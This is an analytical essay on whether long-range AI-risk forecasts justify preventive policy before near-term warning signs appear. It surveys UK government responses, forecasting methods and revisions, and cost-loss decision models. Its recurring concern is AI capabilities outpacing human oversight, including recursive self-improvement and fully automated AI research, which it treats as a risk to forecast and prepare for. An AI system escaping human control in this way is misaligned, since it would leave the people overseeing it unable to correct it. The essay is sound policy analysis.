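# Whether multi-year forecasts of AI risk can guide prevention without short-term warning indicators

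## What the forecasts say and what acting on them means

Forecasts of AI risk estimate when AI systems will be able to do things that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power grid without expert help, guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon, or doing the research that produces the next, stronger AI system. The forecast dates range from a year or two away to the second half of the century. Governments and AI companies have to decide what to do in the meantime, and people who accept the same forecast often disagree about whether it is a reason to prevent the harm now or only to prepare for it.

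Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, faced this decision in November. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the two directors of the AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced AI models. They wrote to Burnham about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. On 30 November, he read one sentence of their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) to a parliamentary committee, and The Straits Times quoted it in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors said they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had come a lot closer in recent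 months.

The sentence contains no date or probability. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, the directors thought that progress could speed up substantially as early as 2027, but admitted that they did not know when or by how much. Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress, and much of their evidence came from the companies' own internal estimates.

Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had given American senators a more definite forecast. Kokotajlo used to forecast the future of AI at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he gave about a 50% chance that companies will have automated the whole AI research process by the end of 2028, and described this as a personal guess.

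Burnham responded to such a warning this year with three steps, none of which stops or slows the training of AI models. He set up a cabinet committee on AI that he chairs, asked AI companies to be open about risks, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 countries to agree at their summit on 27–28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

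### Terms

A *multi-year forecast* is a probability or date, two or more years ahead, for AI reaching a stated capability or causing a stated harm. Kokotajlo's guess qualifies. The sentence that Burnham read out doesn't quite, because it gives neither a date nor a probability, and a speed-up in 2027 would be less than two years away. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said that the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure in the next two years, which gives a period but no probability. Officials have to work with imprecise warnings like these as well as precise ones.

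A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which an AI system could cause severe harm unless safeguards are in place. A model can pass a threshold without doing damage if its safeguards work.

A *short-term indicator* is something observable now that changes the probability of an AI system crossing a threshold within weeks or months. Burnham told the committee that the cyber centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Those reports are evidence of harm already under way, but they are a short-term indicator of an attack on the power grid only if the same abilities lie behind both. The count could also rise because victims have become quicker to report attacks.

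*Prevention* means keeping AI systems from crossing a threshold, delaying the crossing, or putting safeguards in place before it. *Preparation* means acting now to make a later response faster or the eventual harm smaller. The same law can serve as both. For example, a law giving ministers the power to halt a training run is preparation when Parliament passes it and becomes prevention once a minister uses that power.

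*Warning time* is the time between an indicator firing and the crossing of the threshold. *Response time* is the time needed to decide on a preventive measure and put it into effect. An official who waits for the indicator before starting on prevention will succeed only if

warning time − reporting delay > response time

where the reporting delay is however long it takes the official to learn that the indicator has fired. The delay can be considerable. De Zoete and Burnikell pointed out, by Inc. Russia's account, that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them at all.

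Suppose an indicator gives warning nine months before a threshold is crossed, ministers hear of it after three months, and a new law takes twelve more. The law comes into force six months too late. If officials had drafted it beforehand, so that Parliament needed only four months, it would be in force two months before the crossing. Preparation can therefore make later prevention possible.

The biological case has already gone through most of these stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several AI companies tested new models before release in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. For that reason, the companies released the models with additional safeguards, without waiting for proof of danger.

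In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest watching whether AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. They work at RAND, a US research organisation, and disclose that language models did the primary drafting of their text, which the researchers then checked and revised. A forthcoming British bill would make operators of essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

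The table gives an example of each term for the three risks. Examples without a source are hypothetical.

| Term | Cyber | Biological | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year forecast | An AI-powered attack on British infrastructure is possible within two years (National Cyber Security Centre) | A 30% chance that by 2030 a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen | About a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
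| Capability threshold | A model can disable a power grid without expert help | A model gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon | AI systems do the whole research process without people |
| Short-term indicator | A model completes a full attack on a realistic copy of a utility's network | Tests before release cannot rule out meaningful help to novices (Bengio and colleagues) | AI systems automate more than half of AI research (Sarma and colleagues) |
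| Prevention | The developer withholds attack skills from ordinary users | Companies add safeguards before release (Bengio and colleagues) | A company delays a training run until its oversight has caught up |
| Preparation | Operators report serious attacks within 24 hours (ITPro) | Hospitals stock treatments and watch for unusual outbreaks | A government trains its own inspectors |
| Warning time | From the test result to the first model that can disable a real grid | From the unclear test to a model that plainly helps | From the halfway mark to full automation |
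| Response time | Time to agree on access limits and enforce them | Time to build and test the safeguards | Time to pass a law or agree a treaty |

A short-term warning indicator can lead only to preparation, not prevention. After the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, the British government published an open letter asking company boards to make cybersecurity a priority, as Computing reports in *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The government had specific, near-term evidence and still responded by telling businesses to prepare.

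### Three senses of "actionable"

People who argue about whether a forecast is actionable are often arguing about different actions.

A forecast may change a budget without anyone having to show that a threshold is near. The AI Security Institute began this way. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating, and he announced the institute that November, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Such institutes have small budgets by government standards. Associated Press reports in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that the American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

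A forecast may change a plan. Examples include Burnham's cabinet committee and military-style contingency plans. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners work out what to do in a crisis over Taiwan without waiting for agreement on how likely one is.

A forecast may also justify a burdensome restriction now, such as a halted training run, a delayed release or a legal limit on what companies may build. Companies have already accepted such restrictions. InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI said that it lost ground to competitors as a result, and that it did not know whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. But the suspension followed a series of security incidents, so it is not a clear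 example of acting on a forecast. Anthropic's six-week delay to the initial training of new advanced models is a closer example, because the company said it had decided on the delay independently of any incidents.

The serious dispute is about burdensome restrictions. Sarma and colleagues separate investments worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise and the ability to evaluate models, from measures that make sense only under one assumption about timing, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements. Someone who doubts every published date can still support a testing institute, but a year's halt in training is much harder to justify to that person, because the year is lost if the forecast is wrong.

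Forecasts do not automatically lead even to planning. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). When Kokotajlo testified, his forecast date of the end of 2028 was just beyond that limit.

### The two positions

One position holds that a distant forecast is too vague to justify burdensome prevention until near and specific signs appear. The vagueness isn't only about timing. In Sarma and colleagues' example, an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether any particular measure would change that chance. Early restriction also has drawbacks that are hard to see. Sarma and colleagues list compliance burdens that large companies carry more easily than startups, barriers to open-source development,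 limits on the AI tools that defenders use, and research that never begins and so can't be counted.

The measure may also be designed for the wrong scenario. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, and they failed against COVID-19. If planners can get the details wrong for a kind of disaster with many precedents, they have less reason to trust a detailed restriction aimed at something that has never happened.

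The opposing position holds that governments must act on the forecast because near and specific signs may appear too late. This argument is mostly about response time. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, told The Star that the speed of the technology relative to the governments that have to respond to it keeps her up at night. In the United States, Democrats who want limits on AI will control Congress from 2027, but Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), expects the slow pace of lawmaking to hinder them. Sarma and colleagues concede that if very general AI arrives in the late 2020s, the most consequential decisions may come before the evidence that would settle them. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance for Action*, considers the threat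 from automated AI research urgent enough for Congress to act decisively, but it asks for a joint committee, which is closer to a plan than to a restriction.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on AI risks, which can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data, which can leave society exposed.

People who would wait for warning indicators before acting can still fund monitoring and write plans, and many want to do both. Donald Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president differs from theirs because no indicator would change it. People who would act on the forecasts need not believe that any forecast justifies any restriction. Sarma and colleagues warn that appeals to catastrophe, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution.

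Much of the disagreement depends on how much warning an indicator would give, how often it would mislead, how long the response takes, and whether the harm can be undone, all of which differ from one risk to another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts risks along similar lines. Where harm builds up gradually and there is a long time to intervene, it prioritizes monitoring and adjustment. Where the danger is urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, it prioritizes risk assessment before deployment and readiness to intervene afterwards. The same official could reasonably wait on the first kind of risk and restrict early on the second. The size of the restriction also matters, since a six-week delay needs far less evidence than a two-year ban.

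### From forecast to response

Going from a forecast to a prevented harm takes several steps: a decision, an indicator, a trigger and a response. From the forecast, someone with authority learns which capability to expect and roughly when. That person decides what to do based on the forecast alone, including what to watch. A *trigger* is an indicator value at which a named actor has agreed in advance to take a named step. If the indicator reaches that value, the actor responds by taking the step.

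The directors' letter gave Burnham the forecast, and he decided on the cabinet committee and the proposed compact. A trigger would be much more specific. It might require, for example, that if AI systems do more than half of the research at any one company, that company must admit outside inspectors to its training runs within thirty days. AI companies have made similar voluntary promises, known as if-then commitments. OpenAI's leaders have now proposed that companies should show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold, though InfoCom notes that they did not say how anyone would enforce this.

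The steps can fail separately. A sound forecast is of little use to a minister who hasn't chosen any indicators to watch, and a company may see a good indicator triggered but tell nobody. Mengesha and colleagues stress that governments should settle far in advance which institution will respond to a crossing, what powers it will have and what resources it can use. Without that, even a clear signal can have little effect. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown tests designed to stay hard for years, but Sarma and colleagues observe that no single milestone of this kind brought a dramatic change in policy.

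## How reliable multi-year forecasts have been

Nobody can yet score the most important forecasts of AI risk, because the events they concern have not happened. Before acting on these forecasts, officials can judge how far to trust them by looking at how forecasters arrive at their dates, how much those dates have moved, and how earlier or shorter-term predictions turned out.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

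The simplest method is to ask people who work on AI. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 about when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. The median answer moved from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second, according to a review of forecasting methods by Sarma and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys a standing panel of experts. In the panel's first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Because this forecast is about AI's effect on society, it neither supports nor contradicts the 2047 date, which is about what machines can do.

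Survey answers depend on what respondents know and believe. AI researchers know the technical obstacles firsthand, but few have practised forecasting, and the field may attract people who are already optimistic about it.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from many volunteers, reward accuracy, and combine the answers into a community forecast that can be updated faster than a yearly survey when news breaks. The Metaculus median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Platforms can score a question only if it specifies tests that anyone can check, and some versions of the AGI question include a robotics test. Sarma and colleagues think that such lists of tests set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. If so, platform dates will tend to be earlier than survey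 dates even when the forecasters hold the same views.

Trend extrapolation extends past measurements to predict when AI will reach a milestone. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled humans. A model's *task time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The forecaster must judge which point on the extended trend corresponds to the milestone, because the measurements don't determine it.

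Models of AI research also try to represent what drives the trend. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain and when developers would have that much. Her median date was around 2050. With newer trend figures, models of this kind give central estimates of around 2030, but modest changes to the assumptions about the brain can shift the estimate by decades. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the feedback that arises when AI systems help build their successors. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, builds similar models.

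The table shows how forecasts of the same milestone have changed. The dates in different rows are not comparable with one another.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
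| Metaculus | AGI, by the platform's own tests | About 2070 (2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About 2050 (early 2020) | December 2030 (January 2026) |

### Why the dates differ

Part of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. The AI Impacts respondents put full automation of labour 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, and Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires businesses to use the machines. Even when the definition stays the same, reframing the question can move the median forecast by ten to fifteen years.

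Milestones are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as outperforming humans at every task, and in another as carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A system could meet the second description long before it meets the first.

The rest of the disagreement is about AI itself. Some forecasters expect today's methods to reach AGI with more computing power and data, because performance has improved predictably with both across several orders of magnitude. Others, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argue that language models lack an internal model of the world and can't plan, and that AGI will require a different design. Developers may also run short of good training text. One estimate is that they will use up high-quality, human-written public text between 2026 and 2032, and nobody knows how well machine-generated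 text can replace it.

Forecasters also differ over what happens once AI does much of the research. A feedback loop could compress years of progress into months, or limits on hardware, experiments or new ideas could keep progress slow even with many automated researchers. Economists who expect slow change may agree that the technology will arrive early and disagree only about how fast firms will adopt it.

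More data doesn't necessarily make forecasters agree. In a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland work on the same model, but in January 2026 their median dates for AI matching top experts were still about four years apart.

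### How the doubling time changes the answer

A short calculation shows how much a trend forecast depends on one number. Suppose the 50% task time horizon now stands at 16 hours. The number of doublings needed to reach a longer horizon is

log₂(target hours ÷ 16)

Reaching one working month (about 167 hours) takes 3.4 doublings, and reaching one working year (about 2,000 hours) takes 7. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the wait.

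| Doubling time | Wait until one working month (167 hours) | Wait until one working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 10 months | About 1.7 years |
| 4 months | About 13.5 months | About 2.3 years |
| 196 days | About 22 months | About 3.7 years |

All three doubling times have some support. The shortest is close to the recent pace, and the longest is close to METR's original estimate of seven months. The fastest and slowest rates give dates a year apart for the working month and two years apart for the working year, and the gap keeps growing for longer targets.

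The starting point is also uncertain, because sixteen hours is a lower bound at the edge of what METR can measure. If the true horizon were already 32 hours, every wait in the table would be shorter by one doubling time, which is three months at the fastest rate and more than six at the slowest. A one-year horizon on METR's software tasks also wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could do a year of real work.

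The essay *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect the fast pace to end. Time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. The essay attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and software rewards success. Companies at first used little computing power for this training, so they could increase the amount quickly, but that becomes harder once it takes up a sizable share of their total. On this view, the doubling time returns to seven months in 2026 or 2027.

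The earlier gains would remain after a slowdown, however. If horizons double every 3.5 months for two years, they end up about ten times longer than if they had doubled every seven months. Even if the seven-month pace then returns, every later milestone on the trend arrives about two years sooner.

### Sixteen months of revisions

The AI Futures Project has an unusually full record of how its forecasters changed their minds. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but many readers took the scenario's title as a firm prediction.

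Part of the confusion was between the mode, which is the single most likely year, and the median, which is the date by which the probability reaches 50%. A forecaster who thinks AI might arrive soon but could also take decades will have a median later than the mode, because the probabilities of the many later years add up.

In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The forecasters objected that this and similar articles had compared the mode of their old forecast with output from the new model, and had presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. A minister who had read only the coverage would have misjudged the size of the revision and attributed it to the wrong person.

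The forecasts had moved later, but by less than the headlines suggested. All the forecasts in the next table are for the same milestone, AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
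| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier than in January | About 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again | Slightly earlier again |

Kokotajlo attributed the later dates to events running somewhat behind the scenario. Lifland gave other reasons too, including corrections to the old model and early results from its replacement. So part of Lifland's change came from better modelling, and would have been needed even if AI had progressed as he expected.

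The reversal in April 2026 is clearest in the forecasts for a nearer milestone, which the project calls the Automated Coder: the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in task time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

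Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that February, had impressed him. This change removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate. That is a substantial part of his revision, and it was based on an impression of one model's quality that another careful person might not share.

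By August the project wanted to depend less on time horizons, because it was unclear what horizon would amount to full automation of coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other measures. One was the revenue of the leading AI developer. The other, which they preferred, was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version of their method, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

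months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20, and the doubling time at five months. That implies 4.2 doublings over about 21 months, which puts the date in spring 2028. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, roughly what surveys of Anthropic's staff imply after a correction, the date would fall in late 2027.

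The estimate of today's uplift matters even more. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study. If the forecast starts from 1.04 and nothing else changes, reaching 20 takes almost nine doublings and the date moves to the spring of 2030. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the figure in the project's full model, adds only three or four months. The largest uncertainty in this forecast is therefore how much AI helps programmers now, which someone could in principle measure.

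Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than agreement among three separate studies would, because the same few people chose the settings for all three methods and fed them into one model. They admit they may have leaned towards settings that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

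The August update also made all the dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, the forecasters hadn't settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some had assumed they didn't. Forecasts based on the new assumption are more useful to someone considering prevention, because they describe what would happen without intervention. A later arrival also wouldn't prove the forecast wrong if a government or company had deliberately slowed progress. In its November update, AI Futures Project changed its forecast again, to an "intelligence explosion" in 2027.

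### How past predictions turned out

Long-range predictions about AI have a poor record. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that expert predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", as Sarma and colleagues quote them. Forecasters also tended to predict that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they made the prediction.

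That second finding rests on limited data, and recent forecasts don't fit the pattern. The Metaculus median was about 50 years away in 2020 and about seven years away in early 2026. If forecasters had just moved the date one year later each year, the median would still be about 50 years away. They have evidently been responding to something, but they may have responded too much or too little.

Forecasts on nearer questions can be checked against outcomes. Metaculus forecasts have been well calibrated across the questions that have closed, so events given a 70% chance have happened about 70% of the time. But forecasters have made large errors on AI benchmarks. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. These errors led him to move his median estimate for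 the arrival of AGI from 2060 to about 2050, and he has since moved it much earlier. MMLU scores rose from about 43% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86% for GPT-4 in 2023, close to the level of human experts.

Sarma and colleagues see little basis for giving extra weight to the long-range forecasts of superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. Nobody has evidence on whether their forecasting skill matters more for predicting AGI than AI researchers' knowledge of the subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in a tournament on risks to human survival. After months of structured discussion, the groups still disagreed substantially about the danger from AI. At least one group must be far off, but a government can't yet tell which from the tournament's long-range answers.

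*AI 2027* is a useful test because it contains many dated details. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined.

The forecasters judged the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. They also thought they had been about right on how far Chinese developers trailed the leading American company. They had wrongly expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and American companies had weaker security than the scenario described. Their biggest numerical error was on how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, which they measured with a single survey that they suspect was a bad choice.

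This is a respectable result for a detailed story written more than a year earlier, and far better than the record of older forecasts would suggest. But the forecasters graded themselves, and the August grade left out some predictions that they had included before. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping research when the scenario began, so part of the apparent shortfall comes from a wrong starting point. A small difference in the grade changes the forecast date considerably. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed, and in early 2028 at 60%.

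The project's experience also gives some support for distrusting one's own model. In April 2025 a model predicted that a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, would arrive in December 2028. Lifland set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't thought of, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to right. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, made a similar adjustment. He lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

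### What a decision-maker can take from a forecast

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence by robustness, meaning how consistent each signal is and how independent it is of the others. They warn that a high rating does not indicate whether a particular date will prove accurate.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power doesn't guarantee more capability |
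| Capital investment | High | Investors can be caught up in a bubble |
| Forecasts moving earlier across several methods | High | Definitions vary, and the people forecasting are not a representative group |
| Performance improving predictably with computing power and data | Medium | The pattern may break if training methods change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the result |
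| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Economists disagree, and nobody knows how quickly firms will adopt AI |

The ranking seems mostly right, though the high rating for forecasts moving to earlier dates is a little generous. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers read the same news and watch the same benchmarks, and many of them know each other, so they could all be wrong in the same way. Investment isn't fully independent either, since the biggest spenders often publish the boldest forecasts. A firm may also spend heavily just because it fears falling behind.

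Even so, a decision-maker can take seriously the direction in which forecasts have moved. Forecasts from surveys, platforms and models have all shifted to earlier dates since 2020, and the AI Futures Project's move to later dates in 2025 reversed only a small part of that shift. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was still about two decades earlier than it was in early 2020.

The forecasts also give officials a range to plan for. Halstead's figures imply a 40% chance that the Automated Coder has not arrived by January 2030 and a 20% chance that it has not arrived by January 2035, even if nobody slows AI down. Officials should therefore have plans that work if AI automates coding this decade and plans that work if it still hasn't by 2035. Whether Kokotajlo or Lifland has the better median, early arrival is plausible enough that leaving it out of a national risk assessment would be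 hard to defend.

Forecast dates, however, can shift by years within months. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median by about two and a half years, then moved it back by about one and a half within three months. A three-year difference can decide whether a burdensome restriction is justified, although Sarma and colleagues consider the choice between 2027 and 2030 to be of limited operational consequence. Three years is long enough to pass a law, negotiate an agreement or build safeguards that would make the restriction unnecessary. An official who would halt a training run if the threshold were one year away, but not if it were four, can't base that decision on a median that moves this much between updates.

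## When a forecast alone justifies prevention

An official may still be able to act on a forecast whose date could be off by more than three years. A preventive measure is worthwhile if the harm it would avert, on average, exceeds its cost, and some measures meet this test across the whole range of published forecasts. Weather services have used this comparison for about a century to help people decide what to do before they know whether bad weather will come.

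### The basic rule

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out the standard method, the cost-loss model. Suppose a council can grit its roads at a cost C, or leave them and suffer a loss L if ice forms. If the probability of ice is p, leaving the roads alone costs p × L on average, so the council should grit whenever p is greater than C ÷ L. Richardson cites an estimate of 0.125 for this ratio in winter gritting. A council with that ratio should grit whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight, even though the roads will stay clear on most nights near that threshold. For orchard owners the ratio is 0.02 to 0.05, so they should protect their trees at a much lower probability of damage.

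Safeguards on AI will rarely remove all of the harm. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, deal with the same problem by separating the loss that protection can avert from the loss that happens anyway. If e is the effectiveness of a measure, meaning the share of the loss that it averts, the rule becomes

act now if C < p × e × L

For AI, p is the probability that a system crosses a capability threshold in the forecast period. L is the average loss from a crossing if nobody takes the measure, including crossings that do no damage.

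In an invented example, a crossing has a 20% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 1,000, and a measure would avert 80% of that loss. The expected loss averted, p × e × L, is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 160. The measure is therefore worth taking on the forecast alone if it costs 100, but not if it costs 200.

A rough probability is often enough to apply the rule. The measure that costs 100 is worth taking at any probability above 12.5%, so two forecasters who put the chance at 20% and 60% can agree to take it. Their disagreement matters for the measure that costs 200, which is worth taking only above 25%.

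The forecast date matters mainly because it affects the cost of prevention. Suppose a restriction costs 40 a year and has to stay in place until the threshold is reached. The restriction is worthwhile if that takes three years, for a total of 120, but not if it takes six, for a total of 240. Revising the forecast by a few years can therefore make a long restriction no longer worthwhile, while hardly affecting the case for a one-off measure.

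### Adding a warning indicator

So far the official has had only two options, to act or to do nothing. A third is to watch a short-term indicator and act if it fires. How well this works depends on three quantities:

- the *hit rate* h, the share of real threshold crossings that the indicator signals beforehand
- the *false alarm rate* f, the share of cases without a crossing in which the indicator fires anyway
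- the share g of the response that the official can complete within the warning time.

The expected cost of waiting for the indicator is

[p × h + (1 − p) × f] × C + p × (1 − h × g × e) × L

The first part is the cost of responding, which the official incurs after both true warnings and false alarms. The second is the harm that remains because the indicator missed the crossing, the response came too late, or the measure only partly worked. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses the same calculation without g and e to judge ice warnings, and compares the result with whichever costs less, always acting or never acting. A road authority can usually ignore g because gritting takes only hours, but a government that needs a new law has to include it.

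Suppose the indicator detects 80% of crossings and gives false alarms in 10% of the other cases. Without preparation, the official can complete a quarter of the response in time. Spending 15 on preparation lets the official complete all of it.

| Choice | Expected cost if the measure costs 100 | Expected cost if the measure costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 | 200 |
| Act now on the forecast | 140 | 240 |
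| Wait, already able to respond fully in time (g = 1) | 96 | 120 |
| Wait, able to complete a quarter of the response (g = 0.25) | 192 | 216 |
| Spend 15 on preparation, then wait (g = 1) | 111 | 135 |

The indicator fires in 24% of all cases, with true warnings in 16% and false alarms in 8%. Responding therefore adds an average of 24 to the total of 96, and the harm that remains adds the other 72.

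Waiting without preparation is a poor choice in both columns. Compared with doing nothing, it saves only 8 for the cheaper measure and costs 16 more for the more expensive one, because the official pays for a full response but gets only a quarter of the benefit. Users of weather forecasts can make the same mistake. Zhu and colleagues point out that following a forecasting system can cost a user more than relying on past averages.

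Preparation saves 81 in either column after subtracting its own cost. This makes preparing and then waiting the cheapest option for an official who can't already respond in time. Acting now on the cheaper measure is worse than that, but better than waiting unprepared.

### When waiting is the wrong choice

A forecast alone can justify prevention if the measure is inexpensive, there is no good indicator, or the response would be slow. Otherwise, prevention also requires a warning from an indicator.

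With the invented indicator and the same preparation, acting now is better for any measure that costs less than about 62, because waiting for a signal risks missing it. If the measure costs between about 62 and about 470, it is better to prepare and wait. Above about 470, the measure isn't worth taking even after a warning, so the official shouldn't pay for preparation either.

A poor indicator has a similar effect. For the measure that costs 100, if the hit rate falls from 80% to 30%, preparing and waiting costs 181, compared with 140 for acting now. They break even at a hit rate of about 59%. The false alarm rate matters less here because a false alarm wastes 100, while a missed crossing leads to 800 of avoidable harm. The false alarm rate could rise to 46% before acting now became cheaper.

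Even a good indicator can be of little use if the response is slow. If an official spends nothing on preparation, acting now is cheaper than waiting for a warning unless they can complete about two-thirds of the response within the warning time.

A high enough forecast can also make waiting unwise. For the measure that costs 100, preparing and waiting is the cheapest choice when the probability of a crossing is between about 4% and 33%. Above 33%, the official will probably need the measure soon enough that they may as well take it now.

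The calculation assumes that a late response costs no more than an early one, which favors waiting. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) examines this assumption for climate policy. A planner can cut emissions now or first make an observation that reduces uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Waiting is cheaper if late cuts carry no extra cost, and the savings grow with the amount of uncertainty the observation removes, but a large enough penalty for late cuts makes acting now cheaper. Waiting can therefore be best when people learn quickly and the danger develops slowly, while slow learning and a climate that could tip quickly favor early action.

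The penalty does not have to be enormous. If the emergency version of the hypothetical measure costs 200 and the planned version costs 100, preparing and waiting costs 135, only 5 less than acting now.

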